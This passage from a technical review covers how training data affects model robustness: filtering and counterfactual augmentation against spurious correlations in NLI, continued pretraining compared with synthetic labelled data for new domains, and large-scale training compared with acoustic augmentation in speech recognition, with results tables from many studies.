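Suppose "sleeping" appears in 900 examples and 390 of them, or 43.3%, are contradictions. The difference from chance is 0.1 and the denominator is about 0.0157, so z is 6.4, which is very strong evidence of a link. If the word appeared in only 30 examples and 13 were contradictions, the share would be the same but z would be 1.2, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

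The filter builds a dataset in batches. Before adding each batch, it finds the features with the highest z for each label and rejects new examples that have both that label and one of those features. If "sleeping" were such a feature for contradiction, the filter would reject new contradictions containing the word but could still accept examples with other labels that contain it.

GPT-2 had learned the biases of the data it imitated. The filter would have rejected about 85% of the SNLI-style pairs GPT-2 wrote, and adding them unfiltered would have strengthened the spurious correlations. Wu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further to avoid the rejected combinations.

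Adding the filtered examples to MNLI raised accuracy on HANS by 8.2 points for BERT Base, 5.0 for RoBERTa Base, 2.9 for RoBERTa Large and 2.7 for the largest ALBERT. Better models gained less, as they also did from human edits.

Some of BERT's improvement could come from distillation, because a stronger model, RoBERTa, checked the labels. RoBERTa-large had no stronger classifier to learn from, so its gain is better evidence that the data themselves helped, but that gain is no larger than the usual variation between runs. Removing known biases did little on a wider range of tests. Adding the same data raised RoBERTa-large's average on Liu and colleagues' eight tests only from 60.4% to 61.3%.

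### Checking counterfactuals with a teacher

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, had GPT-3 write the counterfactuals. Their method removes one phrase at a time from an SNLI premise (the first sentence of the pair) and has GPT-3 fill the gap so that a different label becomes correct. A teacher, a DeBERTa model with 1.3 billion parameters, then checks the result by calculating

Δ = p(new label | edited pair) − p(new label | original pair).

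For example, if an edit raises the teacher's probability of a contradiction from 0.04 to 0.91, Δ is 0.87. The method keeps edits with a large Δ. When people labelled a sample, 83% of the edits had the intended label, about the same as for edits written by people, and the wording was much more varied.

The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy with and without the counterfactuals. MNLI-hard contains MNLI pairs that a model can't classify correctly from the hypothesis alone, and its column shows the average accuracy over the dataset's two halves.

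| Training data | Examples | HANS | MNLI-hard | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 65.8 | 78.6 | 73.4 |
| Part of SNLI and counterfactuals | 165,000 | 70.1 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| All of SNLI | 549,000 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 64.5 |

The larger number of examples doesn't explain the gains on MNLI-hard and QNLI, since training on all of SNLI gave lower scores on both. But on HANS, ordinary data helped more than the counterfactuals.

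Distillation is a serious concern in this study because the teacher had trained on MNLI, FEVER and ANLI as well as SNLI. Its filtering could have passed on some of what it had learned from MNLI. Leakage from MNLI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the largest OOD gain was on QNLI, which wasn't among the teacher's listed training sets. But Chen and colleagues don't report the teacher's scores, and they didn't train RoBERTa on ordinary pairs that the teacher had labelled.

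### Changing the cue and keeping the label

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, used a different kind of counterfactual, which changes the spurious feature and keeps the label. In a hospital, a caregiver may mostly see patients with one condition, so a model can learn to diagnose it from the caregiver's writing style. Ideally, the training data would include every note as each of the K caregivers would have written it. The model would then minimise

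(1 / NK) Σᵢ Σ_c loss(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ),

where h is the classifier, N is the number of notes, xᵢ(c) is note i as caregiver c would have written it, and yᵢ is the patient's actual condition. Writing style would then no longer predict the condition.

A simpler remedy is to give more weight to the rare examples that contradict the correlation. Suppose two conditions are equally common, and each of two caregivers writes 90% of the notes for a different condition. To balance the four combinations of caregiver and condition, each note in a rare combination would need a weight of 5, and each in a common one a weight of 0.56. The model would then depend heavily on a few notes, so it would need more data to give reliable results. Counterfactual notes avoid this problem if they are accurate.

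Feder and colleagues estimated the missing notes from similar patients. If patient j resembles patient i but caregiver c wrote j's final note, the estimate is

xᵢ(c) ≈ xᵢ,before + (xⱼ − xⱼ,before),

where each x is a vector representing a note and "before" marks an earlier note from the same stay. This assumes that the change in j's notes would also have occurred in i's. On records from other hospitals, the method raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 in identifying medical conditions. Simply asking a language model for more notes helped much less.

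A test on restaurant reviews gives better evidence about distillation. The researchers sampled reviews so that a mention of food correlated with the overall rating, then trained a simple linear classifier. The table gives its accuracy with the original data and with the added spurious correlation.

| Training method | Original data | With spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85 | 64 |
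| Extra weight on rare combinations | 84 | 68 |
| More reviews from a language model | 80 | 62 |
| Rewrites in the style of a similar review | 84 | 70 |
| Rewrites that change whether food is mentioned | 84 | 75 |

Asking the language model for more reviews lowered accuracy, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from the model's general knowledge. The last method worked because the researchers knew which feature was misleading and matched reviews accordingly. The shift was artificial, though, and developers often don't know which features will mislead a model.

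*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general explanation. If a change to the input leaves the correct answer the same, applying it at random works like an experiment on that input. This can reduce bias from a hidden common cause when the change alters the spurious features. That may explain why paraphrasing does little to reduce a bias when the misleading cue survives the rewording.

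### Newer methods

Newer generators make it easier to target a measured bias. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a method that finds two-word phrases closely tied to one label. A language model edits the premises of examples containing these phrases to change the label, and several other models check the results. Each phrase then appears with conflicting labels. But the prompt limits edits to the subject, action or setting, so the method may have the weakness that Joshi and He identified.

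Other methods allow larger changes. *CoBA* (2025) aims to reduce several biases at once. It breaks a text into simple statements of how things are related, alters some of them and has a language model rebuild the text. *SALAD* (2025) also changes how the classifier learns, by training it to represent a text differently from its counterfactual but similarly to another version that keeps the same structure.

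Better generators can still introduce biases by accident. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies counterfactuals to reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. A language model rewrites an answer to make one relevant quality better or worse, but the rewrite can also change irrelevant traits. For example, a more accurate answer might be longer, and the reward model could learn to score longer answers higher. The method therefore also pairs both answers with an unrelated question and labels them as a tie, since neither addresses that question.

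## For a known new domain, is it better to continue pretraining or to add labelled examples?

A hospital or law firm often knows what kind of text its model will process and has plenty of it, but without labels. It can continue pretraining on that text, or turn it into labelled examples by paying people or using another model. Continued pretraining on newer text did little for most classifiers trained on older text, but it could help more in a specialised field, whose text may differ more from the model's original pretraining text.

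The most direct comparison comes from document retrieval, where generated examples worked better than continued pretraining if a stronger model scored them, and using both worked best. Recent work on large language models has largely merged the two approaches.

### Continued pretraining on domain text

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued RoBERTa's pretraining separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. Each collection had 2 to 8 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on two classification tasks from its domain. As a control, they fine-tuned models on the same tasks after continued pretraining on an unrelated domain, such as computer science papers for the news tasks.

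They also tried a method that needs less compute and uses only the text of the task's training set, without its labels. The model goes through this text 100 times, with different words hidden each time. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | RoBERTa | Domain text | Unrelated text | Task text | Domain text, then task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical: chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
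| Biomedical: parts of an abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Computer science: purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Computer science: related terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| News: extreme partisanship | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News: topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Reviews: helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Reviews: film sentiment | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

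Domain text raised the average score by 2.8 points, but more than half of that came from the citation task, which has only 139 test examples. The average gain on the other seven tasks was 1.4 points. Unrelated text lowered scores on five tasks, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit.

Continued pretraining on the task's own text gave better results than pretraining on the much larger domain collection on five tasks, and in one comparison it was almost 60 times faster. But the resulting model was more specialised. After pretraining on the text of the abstracts task, RoBERTa scored 80.4 on the chemicals and proteins task, lower than with no continued pretraining.

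All these models also learned from labelled examples in the target domain, so the scores show what domain text adds to those labels, not whether it can replace them.

### Two datasets where it didn't help

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, found no benefit on either of their text datasets. One task was to detect toxic online comments, scored by the lowest accuracy across groups of comments that mention different demographic identities. The other was to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews by new reviewers, scored by accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which means predictions are more accurate for nine in ten reviewers.

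The researchers had over 1.5 million extra comments and about 269,000 unlabelled reviews by the new reviewers. They compared continued pretraining on this text with self-labelling.

| Training | Toxic comments, worst group | Reviews, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Original labelled data | 66.6 | 54.2 |
| With continued pretraining | 65.7 | 53.9 |
| With self-labelling | 66.9 | 52.3 |
| With true labels for the extra text | 69.4 | 56.4 |

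Even true labels added only 2 to 3 points, so neither method could have gained much. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining text already resembled comments and reviews. They also point out that their tests measure accuracy on small groups within a familiar domain, while Gururangan and colleagues adapted models to new kinds of text. The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap, since Gururangan and colleagues also found small gains from domain text on reviews.

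### A direct comparison in document retrieval

A dense retriever is a search system that turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Developers often train one on MS MARCO, which pairs about 500,000 Bing queries with relevant passages. In *GPL*, Wang, Thakur and colleagues (2021) adapted a DistilBERT retriever trained this way to six specialised collections without any human labels from them.

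Their method, generative pseudo labeling (GPL), makes labelled examples from the target passages:

1. A language model trained on MS MARCO writes several queries for each passage.
2. Existing retrievers find other passages that look relevant to each query.
3. A cross-encoder, which reads a query and passage together, scores how well they match. It is more accurate than a dense retriever but too slow to search a large collection.
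4. The dense retriever learns to reproduce the differences between the cross-encoder's scores.

For a query Q, its source passage P⁺ and another passage P⁻, the target difference is

δ = CE(Q, P⁺) − CE(Q, P⁻),

where CE is the cross-encoder's score. Training minimises the average squared error between δ and the same difference computed from the retriever's own scores.

For example, the language model wrote the query "what is futures contract" for a finance passage. The cross-encoder scored that passage at 10.3 for the query, another passage that defined the term at 8.2, and one that only mentioned it at 0.3. The retriever therefore learns score differences of 2.1 and 10.0. QGen, an earlier method that also generates queries, would treat the other two passages as equally irrelevant.

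The table compares these methods with continued pretraining on the target passages followed by training on MS MARCO. TSDAE is a form of pretraining that deletes 60% of the words in a text, compresses the rest into one vector and reconstructs the original from it. Scores are nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the first ten results. If only one passage is relevant, ranking it first scores 100 and ranking it third scores 50.

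| Method | Finance | Scientific claims | Biomedical | COVID-19 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 26.7 | 57.1 | 52.9 | 66.1 | 45.2 |
| Masked-word pretraining | 30.2 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 69.5 | 46.7 |
| TSDAE | 29.3 | 62.8 | 55.5 | 76.1 | 49.2 |
| QGen | 28.7 | 63.8 | 56.5 | 72.4 | 48.8 |
| GPL | 32.8 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 72.6 | 51.5 |
| TSDAE, then GPL | 34.4 | 68.9 | 61.6 | 74.6 | 52.9 |
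| Word matching (BM25) | 23.9 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| BM25, then cross-encoder | 33.1 | 67.6 | 72.8 | 71.2 | 54.7 |

The choice of pretraining method mattered a lot. Of the six methods that Wang and colleagues tested, three left the average below that of the unadapted retriever. TSDAE did best, but only with text from the target domain. When they ran it on MS MARCO's own passages, the average was 44.4.

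Generated queries alone did about as well as TSDAE, and GPL did better because it also used the cross-encoder's scores. Adding GPL to TSDAE raised the average by 3.7 points, while adding TSDAE to GPL raised it by 1.4. The methods' benefits therefore overlap, but combining them worked better than using either alone.

Much of GPL's advantage seems to come from distilling the cross-encoder. In a test on the finance collection, the researchers made the query generator so random that its queries had almost nothing to do with the passages. GPL still beat the unadapted retriever by about 3 points, while QGen did worse than no adaptation. The cross-encoder also scored higher than any of the adapted retrievers when it reordered BM25's results, so GPL mainly provides some of the cross-encoder's accuracy with less computation per search. BM25 needs no training, and on the biomedical collection it beat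 every adapted retriever.

### Teaching a large model a small collection

A company's manuals might contain only a million words, which is very little text for continued pretraining. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, studied this problem with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% on multiple-choice questions about these texts without access to them, and continued pretraining on the original texts lowered its score. The researchers suggest that the narrow material damaged the model's general English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn it.

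EntiGraph has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each document, then write passages about how pairs and triples of them are related. This produced 455 million tokens, and training on them raised accuracy to 56.2%. Adding more simple paraphrases raised accuracy much less. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the documents, so its prior knowledge can't fully explain the result.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model of facts as links. If a document links A to B and B to C, a new passage can state the link between A and C directly. After t passages, the predicted accuracy is

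Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ),

where p is the share of links stated in the source, C is the further share that can be deduced, and μ(k) is the fraction of those learned at rate aₖ. The sum shrinks towards zero as t grows, so accuracy levels off near p + C. In this model, rewriting makes implied facts explicit but can't supply facts that the source doesn't imply.

The alternative is to train on generated questions and answers. Yang and colleagues trained on 28 million tokens of these and reached about the same accuracy as with EntiGraph. Accuracy rose quickly, but generating the questions cost over $5,000 because GPT-4 had to process a long article to produce each short set. Both methods used the same training procedure, so the experiment compared two forms of synthetic text.

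Two later studies compared more forms. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) had a model propose its own ways to study each document, such as linking facts or drawing analogies, and then write text using them. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts asking for explanations, case studies, discussions and questions with answers.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The first two columns of scores come from Lin and colleagues and the other two from Tang and colleagues. Within each column, the synthetic training sets are the same size.

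| Training text | Obscure facts | Company filings | Wikipedia passages | Articles and short books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 | 31.3 | 39.3 |
| Original text, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 | – | – |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 | 86.9 | – |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 | 89.6 | 52.3 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 | 90.3 | 51.8 |
| SPA | – | – | 91.3 | 57.0 |
| None, but model can read the source | 65.9 | 44.4 | 91.4 | – |

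Questions and answers were much better than paraphrases for obscure facts but no better for company filings. Varied rewriting gave the best score in every column. On the Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-7B generated its own training text, so its improvement from 31.3% to 91.3% can't be due to distillation from a stronger model.

Varied text can also score higher with less data. With 27 million tokens written by GPT-4o, SPA scored 55.5% on the articles and books, compared with 51.3% for questions and answers. But SPA's prompts also produce questions, so this is evidence only against using questions alone.

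Other methods combine the approaches further. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) turns facts from a small collection into instructions and answers, and its gains began to level off at about three paraphrases per fact. *KItCAT* (2026) replaces random tokens in the text during continued pretraining, which improved answers and gave further gains when combined with synthetic rewrites. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) pretrains models from scratch on instructions and answers generated from web documents.

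The questions in all of these tests are about the training documents, so the tests measure how well a model learns a known domain, not how robust it is to an unknown one.

### Forgetting

Adapting a model to one domain can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some general pretraining text into the new material. Yang and colleagues used replay for 10% of their training batches. The 2026 survey *Beyond Static Models* describes replay as simple, widely used and often effective.

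Replay can also help with the new material. When Lin and colleagues expanded their training set to cover many more Wikipedia articles, recall of the original facts fell. They raised the learning rate so that the model could absorb more, which damaged its other abilities. Increasing the amount of general text restored both those abilities and recall of the original facts.

How much a model forgets varies widely. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found no catastrophic forgetting in German clinical models, some of which improved slightly on general tests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions specialised in code and mathematics. It found little to moderate forgetting, with more in the mathematics models. Giving the models worked examples in the prompt recovered some of the loss, so the models still had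 some of that knowledge, but it was harder to elicit.

Continued pretraining can be riskier for chat models, because it may undo their ability to follow instructions. In *IKnow* (2025), ordinary continued pretraining of all the weights lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on one question-answering test from 34.7 to 0.2, while training only a small set of added weights raised it to 37.2. Rewriting the domain text as instructions beat ordinary continued pretraining in 19 of 24 comparisons.

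Presenting new material in a familiar form can help in other settings too. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) rewrote examples from new domains to resemble procedures the model had already learned. In the best case, this cut the largest drop in performance from 42.4 points to 7.1.

### Choosing between them

**Amount of text.** Ordinary continued pretraining suits developers with a large collection of text, although a task's own training text can be enough for a classifier. GPL needs less text. On a news collection, it scored 37.6 with 1,000 passages, below the unadapted retriever's 39.0, but 41.4 with 10,000 and 42.5 with 50,000. Using all 528,000 passages brought no further gain. To teach a large model the contents of a small collection, developers should first expand the collection with varied rewrites.

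Human labels are worth buying when they are cheap. Gururangan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 500 labelled examples from medical abstracts, and it scored 79.3. Continued pretraining on about 180,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset raised the score to 83.4, while labelling them all would have raised it to 87.2. The unlabelled text gave about half the benefit of the labels. When human labels are expensive, labels from a stronger model are a good substitute if that model can already do the task in the new domain. Labels that a model generates for its own training are less reliable.

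Continued pretraining helps most when the new text is unlike the original pretraining text. RoBERTa's pretraining vocabulary overlapped heavily with news and reviews but much less with scientific papers. Gururangan and colleagues found the largest gains from continued pretraining on scientific papers. After continued pretraining on each domain's text, RoBERTa predicted hidden words better in biomedical papers but slightly worse in news. More labelled examples may not fill a gap in knowledge unless they contain the missing facts. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports gains of 9.4% to 14.1% from continued pretraining on medical, legal and financial tests, while fine-tuning for longer barely helped. But longer fine-tuning only repeats the same examples, so this result doesn't show that new examples would fail.

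**Size of the model.** Small classifiers and retrievers can gain from both approaches and have the most to learn from a stronger teacher model. For a large model, supplying the relevant documents with each question is often better. Llama 3 8B scored 60.4% this way on the articles and short books, more than it did after EntiGraph training, and combining the two gave 62.6%. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the right document and no adaptation.

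It is less clear whether larger models forget less. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which they did, but *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The 2026 paper's own experiments suggest that developers who train a model from scratch should include the domain's text from the start, because replay during later training didn't provide the same benefit.

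## Has large-scale training replaced acoustic augmentation in speech recognition?

OpenAI trained the first versions of its speech recognizer, Whisper, on a huge collection of web audio without augmentation. These versions handled noisy rooms and unfamiliar speakers far better than models trained only on clean audiobooks. But in the experiments that vary both the training data and the augmentation, adding simulated noise still improved recognition of noisy speech, and developers were still using it in 2026.

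Acoustic augmentation alters a training recording but keeps its transcript. Common methods add background noise, simulate a room's echo, change the speed, or mask parts of the spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time.

Researchers measure recognition with the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recognizer writes "turn of the kitchen light now", it has made one substitution and one insertion in five words, so the WER is 40%. Lower is better, and a recognizer that inserts many words can score above 100%.

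### How OpenAI trained Whisper

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained a model called Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts, compared with about 1,000 hours in a typical academic dataset. About 117,000 of those hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. The training is weakly supervised because the transcripts are imperfect. Unlike in most text pretraining, the model trains directly on its final task, so Whisper can transcribe a new kind of recording without fine-tuning.

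Radford and colleagues wanted varied audio but accurate transcripts, so they filtered the collection in several ways:

- They removed transcripts that other speech recognizers had probably written. Signs of this included text entirely in capitals or lower case, or without any commas.
- They compared the spoken language with the language of the transcript. If the two differed, they dropped the pair, unless the transcript was in English and could serve as a translation example.
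- They removed near-duplicate transcripts.
- They trained an initial model, looked for large sources on which it made many errors, and inspected these by hand. Many had incomplete or badly aligned transcripts.

Radford and colleagues trained their model on only two or three passes through the data, so it had little opportunity to memorise it. They therefore used no augmentation and relied on the variety of the recordings to make the model robust.

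### Equal on audiobooks, better elsewhere

LibriSpeech, the standard benchmark for English speech recognition, consists of recordings of people reading audiobooks. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model that had been pretrained on unlabelled audio and fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. The two models had the same error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings, so the gap between their scores on other datasets is a difference in effective robustness.

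The table gives WER in percent. "Whisper large" is the original model without augmentation, and large-v2 is a later version. The average covers 13 tests, including some not shown, but excludes clean LibriSpeech.

| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 29.9 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| CORAAL (African American English) | 35.6 | 19.4 | 16.2 |
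| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 28.3 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 65.8 | 25.6 | 25.5 |
| AMI (meetings, distant microphone) | 67.6 | 36.9 | 36.4 |
| Average of 13 tests | 29.3 | 12.9 | 12.8 |

Whisper made less than half as many errors on average. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training data, because Whisper is also a larger model with a different design. The scoring also slightly favours Whisper. Before counting errors, Radford and colleagues standardised spellings, numbers and contractions with rules they had developed while examining Whisper's output. On Switchboard and two other tests, these rules lowered Whisper's error rate more than an independent set of rules did.

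The published comparison used large-v2, which, unlike the first release, was trained with augmentation. OpenAI trained it for 2.5 times as many passes over the data and added SpecAugment, which masks parts of the spectrogram. It also added two other forms of regularization: one randomly skips layers of the network, and the other varies how words are split into tokens.

In English, these changes together lowered the average by only 0.1 points. They helped more in other languages, for which Whisper had much less data. On audiobooks in seven other European languages, the average WER fell from 8.7% to 7.4%. Masking may matter more when data are scarce, but the longer training could also explain the gain. Radford and colleagues don't report a version that changes only the masking.

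### Tests with added noise

Radford and colleagues also added white noise or the sound of a crowded pub to LibriSpeech recordings. They compared Whisper with 14 other models. Twelve had been pretrained or fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and NVIDIA had trained the other two on a mixture of datasets that included it. The signal-to-noise ratio measures how much louder the speech is than the noise. At 40 decibels (dB), the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, and at 10 dB it has ten times.

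When the noise was faint, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, many of the other models made fewer errors than Whisper, and the NVIDIA models did best. But the other models' error rates rose faster as the noise got louder, and Whisper beat them all in pub noise below 10 dB. The Whisper model in this test appears to be large-v2, which was trained with augmentation, so the result isn't clean evidence for training without it.

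The NVIDIA models also show that web audio isn't the only way to get good results. One of them averaged 12.0% on the 13 tests above, better than either version of Whisper, although its training data may have included some from the same sources as the tests. It did worse than Whisper on the dinner parties (30.5%) and distant meetings (39.9%), where noise and echo are strongest.

### Does Whisper need all that data?

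To measure the effect of dataset size, Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized models on random samples of the collection. The average English word error rate was 30.5% with about 3,400 hours, 14.4% with 13,600 and 10.9% with 54,500. The whole collection, 12.5 times as large as the biggest sample, lowered it only to 9.9%. Even the smaller samples came from many different sources, which may explain why they worked so well.

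Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) support this in *OLMoASR*, which describes an open equivalent of Whisper. They gathered 3 million hours of English web audio, selected 1 million, and trained most of their models on 440,000 hours. They used Whisper's architecture and list no augmentation among their training settings.

Their largest model, retrained on 680,000 hours of English, had an average word error rate of 12.6% over 14 tests, compared with 12.2% for the original Whisper large and 11.7% for the newer large-v3. It was slightly better than Whisper large on African American English (18.1% versus 19.4%) but worse on dinner parties (29.4% versus 25.6%) and distant meetings (38.0% versus 36.9%). None of the 14 tests is dedicated to children's speech, so the averages don't show how well these models handle it.

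Filtering mattered more than dataset size in these experiments. Removing recordings whose transcripts contained repeated lines discarded 40% of the data but lowered the smallest model's WER from 37.2% to 22.7%. A slightly larger model improved by only about 2 points when the filtered data grew from 50,000 to 1 million hours. However, the total amount of audio processed in training stayed the same, and a larger model might have made better use of the extra data.

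Ngo and colleagues also compared training on web audio with training on a collection of academic datasets, again keeping the total amount of audio processed the same. They tested the models on recordings of dinner parties and African American English, which the academic collection didn't include. The models trained on web audio made fewer errors on these recordings than expected from their LibriSpeech scores.

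### Varying data and noise together

Narayanan, Misra and colleagues at Google tested combining large-scale training data with simulated noise in *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training* (2018), four years before Whisper. They pooled 162,000 hours of speech, 117,000 of them from YouTube videos and the rest from voice searches, dictation, smart speakers and call centres. For augmentation, they simulated rooms of different sizes, with up to four noise sources and a microphone 1 to 10 metres from the speaker.

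The table gives WER in percent. The narrow training set contains about 35,000 hours of searches and dictation. Neither training set included telephone conversations.

| Training data | Clean dictation | Noisy dictation | Noisy voice search | Telephone conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 7.7 | 30.6 | 17.7 | 31.4 |
| Narrow, with simulated noise | 7.8 | 12.3 | 12.3 | – |
| Pooled | 7.6 | 24.5 | 15.6 | 20.9 |
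| Pooled, with simulated noise | 8.4 | 15.5 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

On noisy dictation, simulated noise cut the narrow model's error by 18.3 points, while pooling varied data cut it by 6.1. On telephone conversations, pooling cut error by 10.5 points, but adding noise to the pooled data made the model slightly worse. Simulation therefore helped most with noise, and varied data helped most with a new kind of conversation.

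Combining pooled data with augmentation gave worse results on noisy speech than augmenting the narrow data alone. Narayanan and colleagues added noise only to searches, dictation and call-centre recordings, which made up about a fifth of the pooled data. They suggest that the model therefore saw too few noisy examples, and that learning so many kinds of variation at once was harder. The noisy tests came from the same simulator as the augmentation, although with different noise recordings, so they probably exaggerate the benefit of augmentation.

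Real recordings provide a fairer test. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained the same transformer on five public datasets, first separately and then together. They then trained the combined model further with added noise and echo. All the models already used spectrogram masking, so the experiment measures the additional effect of noise and echo.

The table gives WER in percent on recordings of dinner parties and on social media videos that Facebook collected. The "extreme" videos have the worst sound.

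| Training data | Hours | Dinner parties | Noisy videos | Extreme videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 79.6 | 37.6 | 50.3 |
| Five datasets | 4,500 | 56.9 | 22.4 | 32.9 |
| Five datasets, with noise and echo | 4,500 | 51.7 | 21.5 | 32.7 |
| Videos from the same source | 5,000 | – | 19.1 | 27.9 |

Pooling helped much more than augmentation, by 22.7 points versus 5.2 on dinner-party recordings and by 15.2 versus 0.9 on noisy videos. Some of augmentation's small gain may come from the additional training. The dinner-party scores aren't comparable with Whisper's, because Likhomanenko and colleagues first combined the signals from 12 microphones to clean up the sound.

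Fine-tuning on a little labelled audio from the new domain made it unnecessary to add noise and echo in training. After fine-tuning on ten minutes of video, the augmented model still had a lower WER on noisy videos, at 20.8% against 21.6%. After ten hours, the two models had WERs of 17.9% and 17.8%, both lower than that of the model trained from scratch on 5,000 hours of video. Narayanan and colleagues found something similar with telephone conversations, where ten hours of fine-tuning lowered the pooled model's WER from 20.9% to 13.2%, slightly better than a model trained from scratch on 700 hours of such conversations.

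### Unlabelled audio from the new domain

Transcribing even ten hours of speech takes work, but developers can often record much more than they transcribe. *Robust wav2vec 2.0* (Hsu, Sriram and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this untranscribed audio helps in pretraining. Wav2vec 2.0 needs no transcripts because its task is to tell the correct representation of each hidden stretch of audio from 100 others taken from elsewhere.

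In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues pretrained a model on TED talks, fine-tuned it on ten hours of transcribed talks and tested it on the harder recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Its word error rate (WER) was 23.4%. When they added unlabelled LibriSpeech audio to the pretraining data, WER fell to 12.8%. WER also fell, from 23.1% to 14.5%, when they kept the total at 450 hours and replaced half of the talks with audiobooks, so the extra amount of audio doesn't explain the improvement.

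In their largest experiments, pretraining on unlabelled target audio closed 66% to 73% of the gap between models trained on out-of-domain labels and models trained on target-domain labels. Continuing the pretraining of an existing model worked about as well as pretraining a new one from scratch on both kinds of audio. But large improvements required a lot of audio. Ten hours lowered WER from 23.1% to only 21.8%, while 100 hours lowered it to 18.8% and 960 hours to 13.9%.

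Pretraining on varied sources also helped in domains absent from all the training data. After fine-tuning on LibriSpeech, models pretrained on a single source had error rates between 31.5% and 43.1% on Common Voice, while a model pretrained on all three sources had an error rate of 27.1%. In supervised training, models trained on several pooled sources also did better in new domains than models trained on one.

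### Which recognizers are most robust?

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested recognizers in 114 conditions, including real accents and distant microphones as well as simulated noise, echo and special effects. The table shows how much the recognizers' error rates rose compared with clean speech. The figures are adjusted for how much each condition reduced the sound quality, so they aren't percentage points. Lower is better, and the average includes conditions not shown.

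| Model | Accents | Background noise | Echo and rooms | Distant microphone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 41.8 | 15.4 |
| Whisper base | 30.1 | 8.7 | 17.9 | 63.9 | 33.6 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet 1.1B | 11.6 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| NVIDIA Canary 1B | 13.9 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 45.7 | 17.5 |
| HuBERT XL | 38.9 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 69.5 | 33.5 |

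Whisper large-v2 was the most robust model on average, but Whisper medium is more informative about augmentation because it was trained without any. OpenAI added masking only to large-v2. Whisper medium still did best in background noise, and echo reduced its accuracy only slightly. Shah and colleagues suggest that Whisper's training data included music, film soundtracks and recordings from many kinds of rooms.

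Whisper base, a 74-million-parameter model trained on varied data, did no better on average than HuBERT XL, which was pretrained on 60,000 hours of unlabelled speech and then fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Across the benchmark, larger models tended to be more robust, while the number of training hours made little difference. The models also differ in design and in the variety of their data, so more data might still help a particular model.

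### Why noise is easier to add to speech than to text

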